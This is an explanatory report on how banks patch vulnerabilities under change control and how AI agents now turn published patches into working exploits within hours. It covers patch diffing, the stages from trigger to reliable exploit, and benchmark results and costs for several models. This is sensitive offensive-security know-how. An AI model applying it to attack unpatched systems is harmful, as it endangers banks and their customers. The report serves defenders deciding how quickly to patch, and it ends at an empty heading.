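# Slow change control and fast patching in banks as the time to exploit shrinks

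## How a security fix reaches a bank's live systems

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a patch is an update that removes it. Patch management is the work of finding out which software updates an organisation needs, testing them and installing them. In banks, patches must also go through change control, the procedure by which staff request, test, approve, schedule and check every change to a live system. Banks keep this procedure strict because a faulty change can stop card payments or shut customers out of their accounts, so a security fix often takes weeks to reach the last machine. Attackers use those weeks to find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch, and AI can now do much of that work in hours.

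Most published vulnerabilities get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies the flaw in a shared public list. An exploit is code or a procedure that lets an attacker make use of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists, so a bank has nothing to install however quick its procedures are. An n-day is a vulnerability whose patch is public but not yet on every machine. Slow change control matters for n-days, where the outcome depends on the exposure window, which is how long a given system stays vulnerable after the patch is available, and the time to exploit, which is the number of days from the patch's release to the first known attack.

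### From the vendor's notice to the last server

In this invented but ordinary example, a vendor releases a patch for an application server, the program that passes requests between a bank's website and its account records. The patch fixes a flaw that lets any attacker who can reach it run commands without a password. The bank has 400 of these servers. The steps below largely follow Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, from the US standards institute NIST. Responsibility for each step varies by bank, and what follows is typical of a large one. In a small bank, one person may do most of the work. Tandem's *Vulnerability and Patch Management*, a sample policy for banks, makes the network administrator responsible for carrying it out.

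The vulnerability management team, part of the security department, hears about a fix first. It subscribes to feeds from vendors, security researchers and the US National Vulnerability Database, and it opens a ticket on the day the fix is released.

Next the team has to find out where the program runs. IT operations keeps the inventory, and each server in it should have a named owner. The faulty code may be inside another product, so a useful inventory lists individual packages and libraries. Organisations used to update their inventories with a monthly or quarterly scan, which Souppaya and Scarfone consider out of date. CSBS, the association of US state bank supervisors, adds that scanning tools should ideally log in to each machine or run on it, because this gives more reliable results than probing from outside. A server missing from the inventory is left out of every later step, including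 reminders.

Then comes triage, where the security team and the system's owner decide how fast to move. They have some public help:

- CVSS scores how severe a vulnerability is, from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counting as critical. The usual published score describes how bad an attack could be and is silent on whether one is likely.
- EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will use the vulnerability in the next 30 days.
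- The KEV catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps, lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

The bank itself has to establish what the server does, whether an outsider can reach it, and which other defences protect it. Souppaya and Scarfone think a fresh risk assessment for every new flaw is not feasible. They recommend that an organisation sort its machines into maintenance groups beforehand, each with a plan for routine patching, for emergencies, and for machines that nobody can patch.

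Suppose a flaw has a severity score of 9.8, but the team leaves the patch in the routine cycle because the servers sit behind two firewalls and there are no known attacks. Another bank might well treat the same patch as an emergency. The argument for waiting is weaker than it looks, because on the day a patch is released, no vulnerability has known attacks unless it is already a zero-day.

Before testing, an administrator downloads the patch and confirms that it comes from the vendor, since a tampered update would put an attacker's code on the bank's servers. The infrastructure team then installs it in a test environment, a copy of the live system with no real customers on it. The team that looks after the application runs regression tests, which repeat tasks that worked before the change to check that they still work. For this server, that might mean logging in, moving money between accounts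 and producing the overnight file for the payments system. Much of this work is done by hand. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) studied changes that financial firms made in 2019, and its report *Implementing technology change* found that those firms still relied heavily on manual testing.

With the test results in hand, the application team writes a change request. It states what will change, on which machines, what could go wrong and how to undo it. What happens to the request depends on its type, in a scheme that most large IT departments share:

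- A standard change is a low-risk, repetitive one for which the approval already exists. Staff record it and go ahead.
- A normal change needs its own assessment, approval and slot in the calendar. Significant ones go to the change advisory board, a group from operations, security and the business that often meets weekly.
- An emergency change may skip or shorten the normal steps, with a review afterwards.

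Banks have to sort changes because no weekly meeting could discuss them all. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* gives the FCA's average for 2019 as 35,000 changes to live systems per firm, or about 670 a week. Even for the changes they do see, boards may do less checking than their name suggests. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that boards in the FCA's sample approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that the regulator suspected they act more as "flight control" than as assurance. If so, their main use is to stop changes from conflicting with each other. The approval rate alone can't settle this, though, because teams that expect hard questions may bring only well-prepared changes.

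An approved change waits for a maintenance window, a scheduled period, often early on a Sunday morning, when staff may change systems or take them down. Operations and the business owner agree on the windows. Some machines can restart only during a monthly outage. During a change freeze, such as the one many banks hold at year-end, ordinary changes get no window.

System administrators install the patch, or the vendor does if it runs the system. They usually do a staged rollout, starting with a few machines and adding more only if those keep working properly. In the example, 40 servers get the patch on the first weekend and the other 360 on the second. If the bank skipped earlier patches that this one depends on, the administrators must install those first, which turns a small change into a large one. If something breaks, they restore the old version.

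The security team scans the servers again to verify the fix. It checks running programs as well as installed files, because a program that hasn't been restarted still runs the old code from memory. The checks have to continue afterwards, because restoring a server from an old backup also restores the vulnerability. In September 2026 the FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* listed "evidence of closure" as a possible bottleneck in fixing vulnerabilities, along with validation capacity, patch testing and emergency change controls.

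The emergency route follows the same order in less time. Souppaya and Scarfone would still patch a few machines first to confirm that the update is intact and doesn't break the software, but they allow minutes to a few hours for this and complete the rollout over the following hours or days. A few senior people approve the change by phone. If the patch is faulty or a system can't go down, the bank uses a compensating control, a measure that reduces the risk while the vulnerability remains, such as switching off the vulnerable feature or cutting the server off from most of the network.

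### What slows a bank down

Much of this would be familiar in any large company, but several features of banks stretch it out.

Many banks keep their accounts on core systems that are decades old, with newer services attached around them. According to the consultancy Deloitte, a change to one component can affect others, so a bank has to test widely before it installs anything. *Vulnerability management*, from the operational risk association ORX, reports that participants in a 2026 ORX forum said firms were being asked to "solve a 20-year problem in 6 months".

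Banks also depend on software and services that they can't fix themselves. If a vendor runs the online banking site or the cash machines, the bank can only press the vendor to install the patch. Even for systems on the bank's own premises, a contract may allow only the manufacturer to install patches. Banks often share a supplier, so one late fix can leave many of them exposed at once. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bank of England governor Bailey (2026) counted shared suppliers among the ways a faster pace of attack could spread through the financial system. In *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, Clancy (2026) reported calls in December for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

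Card payments, cash machines and mobile apps run day and night, which leaves few quiet periods for a restart. If a service runs on several servers, staff can patch them one at a time while the others carry the load, but an old core system may have no spare server.

Supervisors hold a bank to account for outages as well as breaches. In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement that firms should be able to fix vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", and should mitigate the operational risks of doing so.

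### A monthly cycle in numbers

Many organisations group routine patches into a monthly cycle so that they can test and restart systems once for the whole batch. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021), most firms in the FCA's review changed their core systems between once a month and once a quarter.

If a cycle starts every 30 days and the vendor releases its patch on a random day, the wait for the next cycle is between 0 and 30 days, and 15 on average. Notice, inventory and triage fit within that wait, and the remaining steps take additional time. The durations in this table are illustrative, for the 400 servers above.

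| Step | Days it adds | Days since release, average case |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next cycle to start | 15 (0 to 30) | 15 |
| Prepare the test environment | 2 | 17 |
| Regression tests | 7 | 24 |
| Wait for the weekly change advisory board | 3 | 27 |
| Wait for the weekend window; install on 40 servers | 2 | 29 |
| Watch those servers; install on the other 360 a week later | 7 | 36 |
| Verification scan | 1 | 37 |

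Most of the servers therefore have an average exposure window of 36 days, with a range of 21 to 51. A quarterly cycle raises the average wait to 45 days and the average window to 66. A bank can shorten the wait for patches from vendors that publish on a fixed calendar, as Microsoft does with its main monthly release, by starting its own cycle on the release day. This doesn't help with patches that other vendors release whenever they are ready.

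Testing takes only seven of the 36 days, and in this example cutting it to four would save nothing. The tests would end on the sixth day of the cycle, a day after the board met, and the change would still wait for the meeting on the twelfth. The bank would gain a week only if it could finish testing in three days. Much of the delay comes from scheduling, which is easier to change than an old core system. Some of the waiting is useful, though. The week between patching the first 40 servers and the rest is also a test, and probably a better one than laboratory testing, because real customers are using the machines.

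According to Souppaya and Scarfone, installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time but raises the risk of disruption, while longer testing lowers that risk but gives attackers more time, takes staff time, and can still miss problems. Whether longer testing is worth the risk depends on how quickly attackers move. If they need two months to build an exploit, even the unlucky case of 51 days is tolerable. In November, Financial News (2026) reported in *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch flaws* that advanced AI can let attackers exploit vulnerabilities within hours or days, according to the regulators, instead of the usual weeks or months. CMORG, a group in which UK financial firms and authorities plan for disruption, had already told firms in June that fixes may have to take days instead of weeks, according to *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience*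 (A&O Shearman, 2026). In the average case above, an attacker with a working exploit on day 10 could attack any of the 400 servers, and the bank would not start testing the patch for another seven days.

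## Why banks test before they install: outages caused by changes

Change control exists because firms cause many of their own outages. In 2019 financial firms reported nearly 1,000 material incidents to the FCA, and changes caused 17% of them. The Investment Association (2021), a trade body for UK fund managers, puts the share at 20% for the year to September 2018. In detailed records that the FCA collected from 23 firms, changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed but 24% of those that the firms rated as high severity.

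The case for testing security patches slowly starts with these figures. A vendor tests a patch on its own machines and can't reproduce each bank's mix of old and new systems. A fault can hit every customer at once, and some changes can't be undone. A bad patch also does its damage soon after the bank installs it, while an open vulnerability does damage only if an attacker exploits it. Faster attackers weaken only the last of these reasons.

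### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million on unwanted trades made in 45 minutes, because a technician had left one server out of a software update. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

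The update was for a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had written the new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors that was starting that day. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The setting started the new function on servers that had the new code, but it still started Power Peg on any server that didn't.

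Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, on a few of its eight servers at a time. The technician missed the eighth server, and Knight had no written procedure that required a colleague to check. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but it no longer stopped after Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program in 2005 without retesting. When trading opened, the eighth server kept sending orders that it had already filled, and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

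Knight could have caught the mistake before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the incident, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because those servers then started running Power Peg too.

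According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server and prevented the event. Such a check takes minutes and happens after installation, so a longer wait for approval would probably have made no difference. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013).

### TSB, 2018

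The British retail bank TSB ran on systems rented from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took TSB over, it had its own IT company, SABIS, build a replacement. TSB, which then had 5.2 million customers, moved to the new platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. It moved most of its operations at once and could not realistically go back to the old systems.

The new platform ran in two data centres that shared the live traffic, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test how both performed together, but in the weeks before the move it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, found in its *Final Notice* (2022) that TSB took this decision informally and didn't document it. The IT department saw no risk in the decision and therefore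 didn't raise it with the committees in charge. After the move, configuration errors across the two data centres made customers' online and mobile sessions fail. The PRA claims only that without the joint test TSB lost a chance to find some of these errors beforehand.

TSB's migration had formal approval. Its board considered a 972-page memo in which each business function attested that it was ready and the risk and audit departments gave their opinions. But the final report on performance testing had arrived only the previous afternoon, and eight days earlier the board had approved a notice that committed TSB to leaving the Lloyds platform. The memo on the tests did not explicitly mention the untested data centre, so the board had little chance to ask about it.

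The failure affected all 550 branches as well as telephone, online and mobile banking, and TSB did not return to normal until December. TSB (2019) put its costs after the migration at £330.2 million, of which it provisionally expected to recover £153 million from SABIS. It made a pre-tax loss of £105.4 million for 2018, after a profit of £162.7 million the year before. BBC's *TSB suffers £105m loss after computer chaos* reports that the bank received 204,000 complaints and that about 80,000 customers moved their accounts elsewhere during 2018, about 30,000 more than in 2017.

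Years later, in December 2022, the Bank of England announced fines of £48.65 million for TSB, £29.75 million from the FCA and £18.9 million from the PRA. Both figures include a 30% discount for settling. The PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 (*Final Notice*, 2023).

### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file of new detection rules. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but the file had already crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. The outage disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare,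 among others.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February the company released a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 input fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Until July, every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matched anything, so the program never had to look the value up. One of the July rules required a specific value there. The program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had passed the file because it was also built for 21 inputs.

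Customers' machines had run rules of this type since March, and more than four months of use didn't expose the fault because no earlier rule had used the faulty field. CrowdStrike lacked a test that put a specific value in every field. It also sent these files to all connected machines without a staged rollout. Machines crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the rules covered, so a trial on a small group would probably have revealed the problem quickly.

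A bank's change control could not have stopped the file. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could choose to run the newest version of the main program or stay one or two versions behind. Rule files came separately, straight from CrowdStrike's cloud, and any connected Windows machine with a version from February or later could receive them. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollout for these files and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

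Most firms in the FCA's review did not track changes made by their suppliers. Of the incidents that regulated firms reported in 2019, 18% came from third parties, and changes caused 22% of those.

### How often security patches fail

These cases are poor evidence about ordinary patches. Knight was adding a trading feature, and TSB was replacing its whole platform. CrowdStrike's file was a security update, but it added detection rules and didn't fix a vulnerability. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 is a closer comparison, because it followed a change meant to protect customers from a newly published flaw. To decide how cautious to be with ordinary patches, a bank needs to know how often they fail. Researchers have measured this mainly for open-source software, where the history of code changes is public.

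Researchers estimated in 2017 that the first fix was incomplete for about 7% of published vulnerabilities and introduced a new error for about 5%. They studied about 3,100 vulnerabilities and found 682 (22%) for which developers had made more than one edit to fix the same flaw. They set aside 242 whose edits all came within 24 hours, which suggests a single fix in several pieces, and examined by hand a random 50 of the remaining 440 (14.2% of the total). The first fix was incomplete in 26 of the 50 and introduced a new error in 17, including four with both problems. The estimates apply these proportions to the 14.2% and assume that the sample is typical. The real rates may have been higher, because the search only found later edits that explicitly referred to the vulnerability or to the first fix.

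More recent work gives lower figures:

- Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, looked for supplementary patches to 8,100 security patches and found them for 476, or 5.9%. In 84.6% of those cases the public vulnerability reports did not disclose that a second patch was necessary.
- Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, started from 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches and examined the 1,646 for which the US National Vulnerability Database listed several. They classed 641 as incomplete fixes and 119 as fixes that introduced bugs, which is 2.6% and 0.5% of the 25,113.

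Those lower figures don't show that patches have improved, because Qi and colleagues counted only the follow-up patches that the database lists. If most follow-up patches never reach the public reports, as Woo and colleagues found, any such count will be too low.

An incomplete fix can be hard to spot. Qi and colleagues describe a 2012 flaw in XFS, a Linux file system, where the first patch rejected any count above a maximum. The program stored the count in a form that allowed negative numbers, so a very large value could be read as negative and pass the check. The complete fix came 18 days later, and in the meantime the first patch could have given attackers a clue to the flaw.

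A bank gains nothing by delaying an incomplete fix, because the original flaw stays open and regression tests would be unlikely to notice the gap anyway. The bank does have to watch for the follow-up patch, which in the 2017 sample took a median of 181.5 days. Testing and waiting help with fixes that introduce errors. The median correction for those took 33 days, so a bank with an average exposure window of 36 days would avoid about half of them through delay alone. At an error rate of 5%, that is two or three patches in every hundred, and the bank leaves all hundred flaws open in the meantime. Even this probably overstates the benefit of delay, because many of the errors would never have stopped a bank's systems.

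AI-written patches could raise the failure rate. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* tested such patches on six recent flaws that needed complex fixes. Only 26.0% of the patches removed the flaw without changing how the application behaved or creating new security problems. Because the cases were hard and some prompts contained inaccurate information, the figure is weak evidence about routine patches that a vendor has reviewed.

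### Do approval boards prevent failures?

The 23 firms in the FCA's review were eight wholesale firms, eight retail firms and seven insurers. Their records can be used to compare types of change.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | over 33,000 | 1.5% |

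The overall rate is approximate because the FCA puts the number of incidents caused by changes at 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another.

Major changes usually need the board's approval, and they failed more than twice as often as the average change. These changes are also harder, so their failure rate doesn't show that boards are useless. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller pieces.

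The approval rate of over 90% is just as hard to interpret. Suppose that boards reviewed every major change and rejected a full 10%. They would then have stopped about 7,600 of 75,600 requests, leaving the 68,000 changes that went ahead. If the rejected changes would have failed at the usual rate of 3.8%, the boards prevented about 290 incidents. If one in five would have failed, they prevented about 1,500, a large number compared with the 2,600 that major changes did cause. Some boards, however, rejected nothing in 2019, so any help they gave was indirect.

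Boards also rely on others to tell them which changes are risky. According to *SENTRY* (2026), which describes work at Royal Bank of Canada, many major incidents at financial institutions come from changes that staff had rated as low risk. The person requesting a change fills in a questionnaire, often without knowing which other applications depend on the system or whether similar changes have caused trouble before. The system in the paper instead estimates the risk from 27 features of the change and the text of the request, regardless of how the requester rated it.

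The main evidence against approval boards comes from the DevOps Research and Assessment programme, which surveys people who build and run software. *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by people outside the team, such as a board or a senior manager, was associated with slower delivery. The programme found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Its explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier. According to a passage from the programme's 2018 book *Accelerate*, reproduced in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, firms with outside approval also took longer to restore service after a failure.

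These are correlations between survey answers, and respondents report their own failure rates. Firms with fragile old systems may set up boards because they have had outages, which would hide any benefit from the boards. If boards mostly see the riskier changes, an equal failure rate could mean that the boards are helping. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a finding that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Part of that difference is built into the performance score, which includes how quickly a change reaches live systems, because waiting for a board slows the change down.

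The programme's 2019 report also found that the fastest teams were the most stable, and concluded that there is no inherent trade-off between speed and stability. Evidence from finance is more mixed. The FCA found fewer failures at firms that released small changes often, but slightly more at firms that did a larger share of their development using DevOps, where the same engineers build and run the software. The sample was too small for the FCA to draw a firm conclusion about DevOps. Firms with long-established governance also did better, though the FCA compared how long the arrangements had existed, not how strict they were.

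### Which parts of change control earn their time

The evidence most strongly supports testing that reproduces live conditions. TSB's tests did not cover how its two data centres worked together, and CrowdStrike's did not cover the kind of rule that caused the crash. In both cases, a better test would have helped more than a longer one. Leaving a patch in a queue before testing it helps only by giving other users a chance to find the fault first.

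The evidence for small releases is reasonably good but only correlational. Firms in the FCA's review that deployed at least weekly mostly had automated deployment, and firms that released often tended to have little legacy technology, which may explain part of their success. Small releases could still plausibly help, because staff have fewer possible causes to check when a small change goes wrong. This is a reason not to save up a quarter's worth of patches for one weekend.

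Rollback matters too, and it failed differently in each of the three cases. TSB could not roll back. Knight's old version was itself dangerous, and CrowdStrike withdrew its file too late for machines that had already crashed. Participants in the FCA's workshops stressed that firms should test their rollback plans beforehand. A bank that has practised restoring the old version can install a patch with less testing, since a mistake disrupts service for minutes or hours instead of days.

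The evidence for making a security patch wait for a weekly board is weak. Emergency changes, which the FCA defines to include urgent security patches, caused incidents slightly less often than changes in general, even though they skip or shorten some of the usual checks. The FCA suggests the rate may look lower because firms don't open a new incident when one is already open for the problem they are fixing. Firms with more legacy technology also had more emergency changes and more failures among them, so a bank with old core systems can't assume the average applies to it.

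Banks often can't drop approval, because regulators commonly require that someone other than the author approve a change. But the approval doesn't have to happen in a meeting. A colleague who knows the system can review the patch on the day the tests finish and confirm afterwards that it reached every server, a check that Knight lacked.

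## How a published patch becomes an attack, and what AI changes

A bank that takes 36 days to install a patch is relying on attackers to take longer than that to exploit the flaw, as they often did in the past. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in a widely used remote-access product, took only about two weeks. Of 25 n-days that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit. Attackers needed this time because turning a patch into an attack was slow, specialised work.

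### Why a patch helps an attacker

A large program has millions of lines of code, and a flaw may be in only a handful of them. Without help, an attacker has to search all of it. A patch narrows the search because fixing a flaw requires changing the program, and anyone who has the old and new versions can compare them to see what changed. This technique is called patch diffing.

Suppose a program stores a customer's name in a space that holds 64 characters but doesn't check the name's length. The patched version rejects longer names. An attacker who spots the new check learns where the flaw is and can infer that the old version accepts longer names and overwrites whatever is stored next to them.

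The comparison is easiest with open-source software, whose developers publish each change, usually with a short note. Vendors of closed-source software ship only the compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without the names and comments that help programmers follow the code. An attacker first has to reconstruct readable code from both versions. Security fixes also tend to arrive mixed with unrelated changes. Among the 100 pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs in *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the median pair differed by about 1,000 lines of source code in 30 files.

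For open-source software, the fix often appears before the public warning. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 CVE entries that link to a fix on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In 97.1% of cases the developers had posted the fix before the CVE entry appeared, by a median of 18 days. An attacker who watches the code can start work in that time, while a bank that waits for the CVE notice doesn't yet know it has a problem. Even if the bank knew, it might have nothing to install, because developers don't always release a fix when they post it.

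### The stages, and who used to do them

| Stage | Starts from | Produces | Skill it traditionally needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the change | Old and new versions | A short list of changed parts | Little for open source; reverse engineering for compiled programs |
| Understand the flaw | The changed parts | An explanation of what goes wrong and who can cause it | An experienced security researcher |
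| Trigger it | The explanation | An input that makes the old version misbehave, usually by crashing | The same researcher, with much trial and error |
| Make it a reliable exploit | The trigger | Code that gives the attacker control nearly every time | A specialist in that kind of software |
| Find exposed targets | The exploit | A list of organisations that still run the old version | Little for systems on the internet; much more for internal ones |

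The scarcest experts worked on the fourth stage. A crash only interrupts a service. To take control, an attacker has to make the faulty program do what they want, and operating systems make this hard, for example by placing a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. An exploit that works against one version may also fail against the next. According to Wijayadi and colleagues, going from a compiled patch to a working exploit often took days or weeks.

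Researchers usually call the output of the third stage a proof of concept. Press reports sometimes call it an exploit, so a headline about exploits built in minutes may refer to something that only causes a crash. Below, "trigger" means an input that sets off the flaw, and "exploit" means an attack that uses the flaw to gain something.

### From a patch to a trigger

AI is now good at finding triggers. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent (a model that can run tools and act on the results) 100 patches for flaws in the Linux kernel. For each patch, the agent had a test machine running the unpatched kernel, but no internet access. It triggered 56 of the flaws, averaging 19 minutes and $4 per flaw including failures, and repeated runs raised the total to 64. Researchers had already shown that all 100 flaws were exploitable, so an attacker who picked kernel patches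 at random would do worse.

Tran and colleagues tried something similar with 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, ready-made components that developers use to build many websites. Their system received the fix and the package's code but no report describing the flaw. It succeeded on 58.4% of the flaws with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and on up to 85.3% with the newer Qwen3.7-Plus, at an average cost of at most 25 cents per flaw. Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded on 77.9% when asked directly, without the researchers' method for learning from failed attempts, so most of the gain came from the better model. Some of these flaws may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the results. For instance, the flaw used as the paper's example dates from 2018.

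These JavaScript flaws matter to banks because they are simple. Some let an outsider's text run as a command on the server, so input that triggers the flaw is already close to an exploit. The blogger valmarelox reported in *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* that an AI system produced working exploits from public notices and patches in 10 to 15 minutes, for about $1 each. The system tested each exploit on an application it had also built, so some might fail against the real product.

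Closed-source vendors can't rely on keeping their code secret either. In the CyberBinGym test, Wijayadi and colleagues gave agents the compiled programs from before and after each fix, but no source code or description of the flaw. GPT-5.6 triggered 88 of the 100 flaws, Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and Kimi K3 triggered 64. GPT-5.6 averaged 2.1 hours and $28 per program.

Wijayadi and colleagues also measured how much the patch itself helps by running GPT-5.6 on 20 of the programs with and without the fixed version. With the fixed version, the agent triggered 18 flaws instead of 11 and built five exploits instead of two, and the average cost fell from $37 to $31. Twenty programs is a small sample, but the agents' logs from the main test support the result. In 17 of the 26 successful exploits there, the agent found the flaw it used directly from the differences between the two versions.

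### From a trigger to control

The next stage, building an exploit, remains much harder. On the same 100 programs, GPT-5.6 built 20 exploits, Claude Opus 5 built six and Kimi K3 built none. The researchers had left out several common protections. When they added these to the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, it succeeded on only two. Some of that drop may be chance, because the same agent can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

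*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested this stage separately, using 898 real flaws in everyday programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. AI agents received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. With standard defences off and two hours per flaw, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April only to selected partners, exploited 157 flaws (17.5%). GPT-5.5 exploited 120, GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and no other model exploited more than 15. With the defences on, Mythos Preview still exploited 45 of its 157 flaws, and GPT-5.5 still exploited 21 of its 120.

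These counts probably underestimate what the models could do. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, each agent had one attempt per flaw, and Mythos Preview was still adding successes when Wang and colleagues gave it six hours.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra exploited 42.4% of the ExploitGym flaws, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran its own two models without a time limit, while the main results from May came from two-hour runs, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI reported that removing the limit made little difference because its models work quickly. Models may also have seen older flaws in training, so OpenAI tested Astra on 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026, and it took control in 39.0% of attempts. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of V8 flaws from Carnegie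 Mellon University. Mythos Preview had earlier beaten GPT-5.5 on that set by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

### The whole route from fix to exploit

Two projects started from a published fix and produced a working exploit. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) studied Android phones, which run a modified Linux kernel. A Linux fix passes through several parties before it reaches a phone, and anyone can read it in the meantime.

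Shehada and Qian started with 10,301 Linux flaws that received CVE numbers between January 2024 and September 2026. Automated filters cut the list to 152 that seemed to affect Android, for about $1,160. The researchers then gave a GPT-5.6 agent each public fix and a virtual phone. The agent triggered 38 of the 152 flaws from an ordinary app and turned 17 of them into exploits that gave the app full control of the phone. A separate program checked every exploit on a fresh virtual phone with the normal defences on. The researchers also tried nine of the exploits on real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, and 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

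A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's working time and $321. Including screening and all failed attempts, the cost was $1,692 per exploit. Most failures reached the project's limit of $1,250 per flaw, so a larger budget would probably have produced more exploits.

The 17 exploits are only 11% of the 152 candidates, but an attacker needs just one that works today. Together they covered the whole period since the Pixel 9 went on sale in August 2024. The agent also adapted all 17 to a newer version of the same kernel for a median of $12 each, and to a neighbouring kernel line for $33, so an organisation can't count on its slightly unusual version for protection.

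The Linux fixes took a median of 181 days to reach the Pixel phones. This figure covers only eight combinations of flaw and phone. It leaves out nine others that were still unpatched when the study ended, so the typical wait is probably longer. The figure doesn't apply to banks' servers, which get their fixes by shorter routes. But banks face a similar delay, because many commercial products contain open-source parts. When the developers of such a part publish a fix, the bank has to wait for its vendor to include it in the product.

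Anthropic ran the other test, published in June 2026, on flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that all of them became public after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. On Firefox, Mythos Preview built its first exploit in under an hour and eight in about 12 hours, while three other Claude models built four between them, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026), says that if the model had started when Mozilla published the fix, it would have had that first exploit 18 days before the corrected Firefox came out.

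Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Mythos Preview received the compiled files from before and after the patch, along with public information about them. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reports that Mythos Preview triggered 18 of 21 flaws, the first in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours. It then built eight exploits for about $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. The slowest took 5.7 hours. These exploits turn an ordinary account on a Windows machine into one with full control, so an attacker must first get onto the machine some other way.

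The other tests are easier to compare by cost per success. The figures below include failed attempts and cover only the fees for using the models.

| Test | Starting point | Defences | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Source-code fix, JavaScript packages | None to defeat in most cases | Up to 85.3% | Under $0.50 |
| Pu and colleagues | Source-code fix, Linux kernel | Not relevant to a trigger | 56 of 100 (triggers only) | About $7 |
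| Wijayadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 | Compiled programs before and after | Mostly off | 20 of 100 | About $140 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Triggering input and source code, no patch | Off | 120 of 898 | About $260 |
| Shehada and Qian, GPT-5.6 | Source-code fix, Android | On | 17 of 152 | $1,692 |

The costs differ by a factor of several thousand, mainly because the targets differ. The cheapest successes were against simple flaws in web components, and the most expensive were against a phone's kernel with its defences on. Even the highest cost would be small for a criminal group that expects to steal from a bank, and the group can use the same exploit against many victims.

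### Open-weight models

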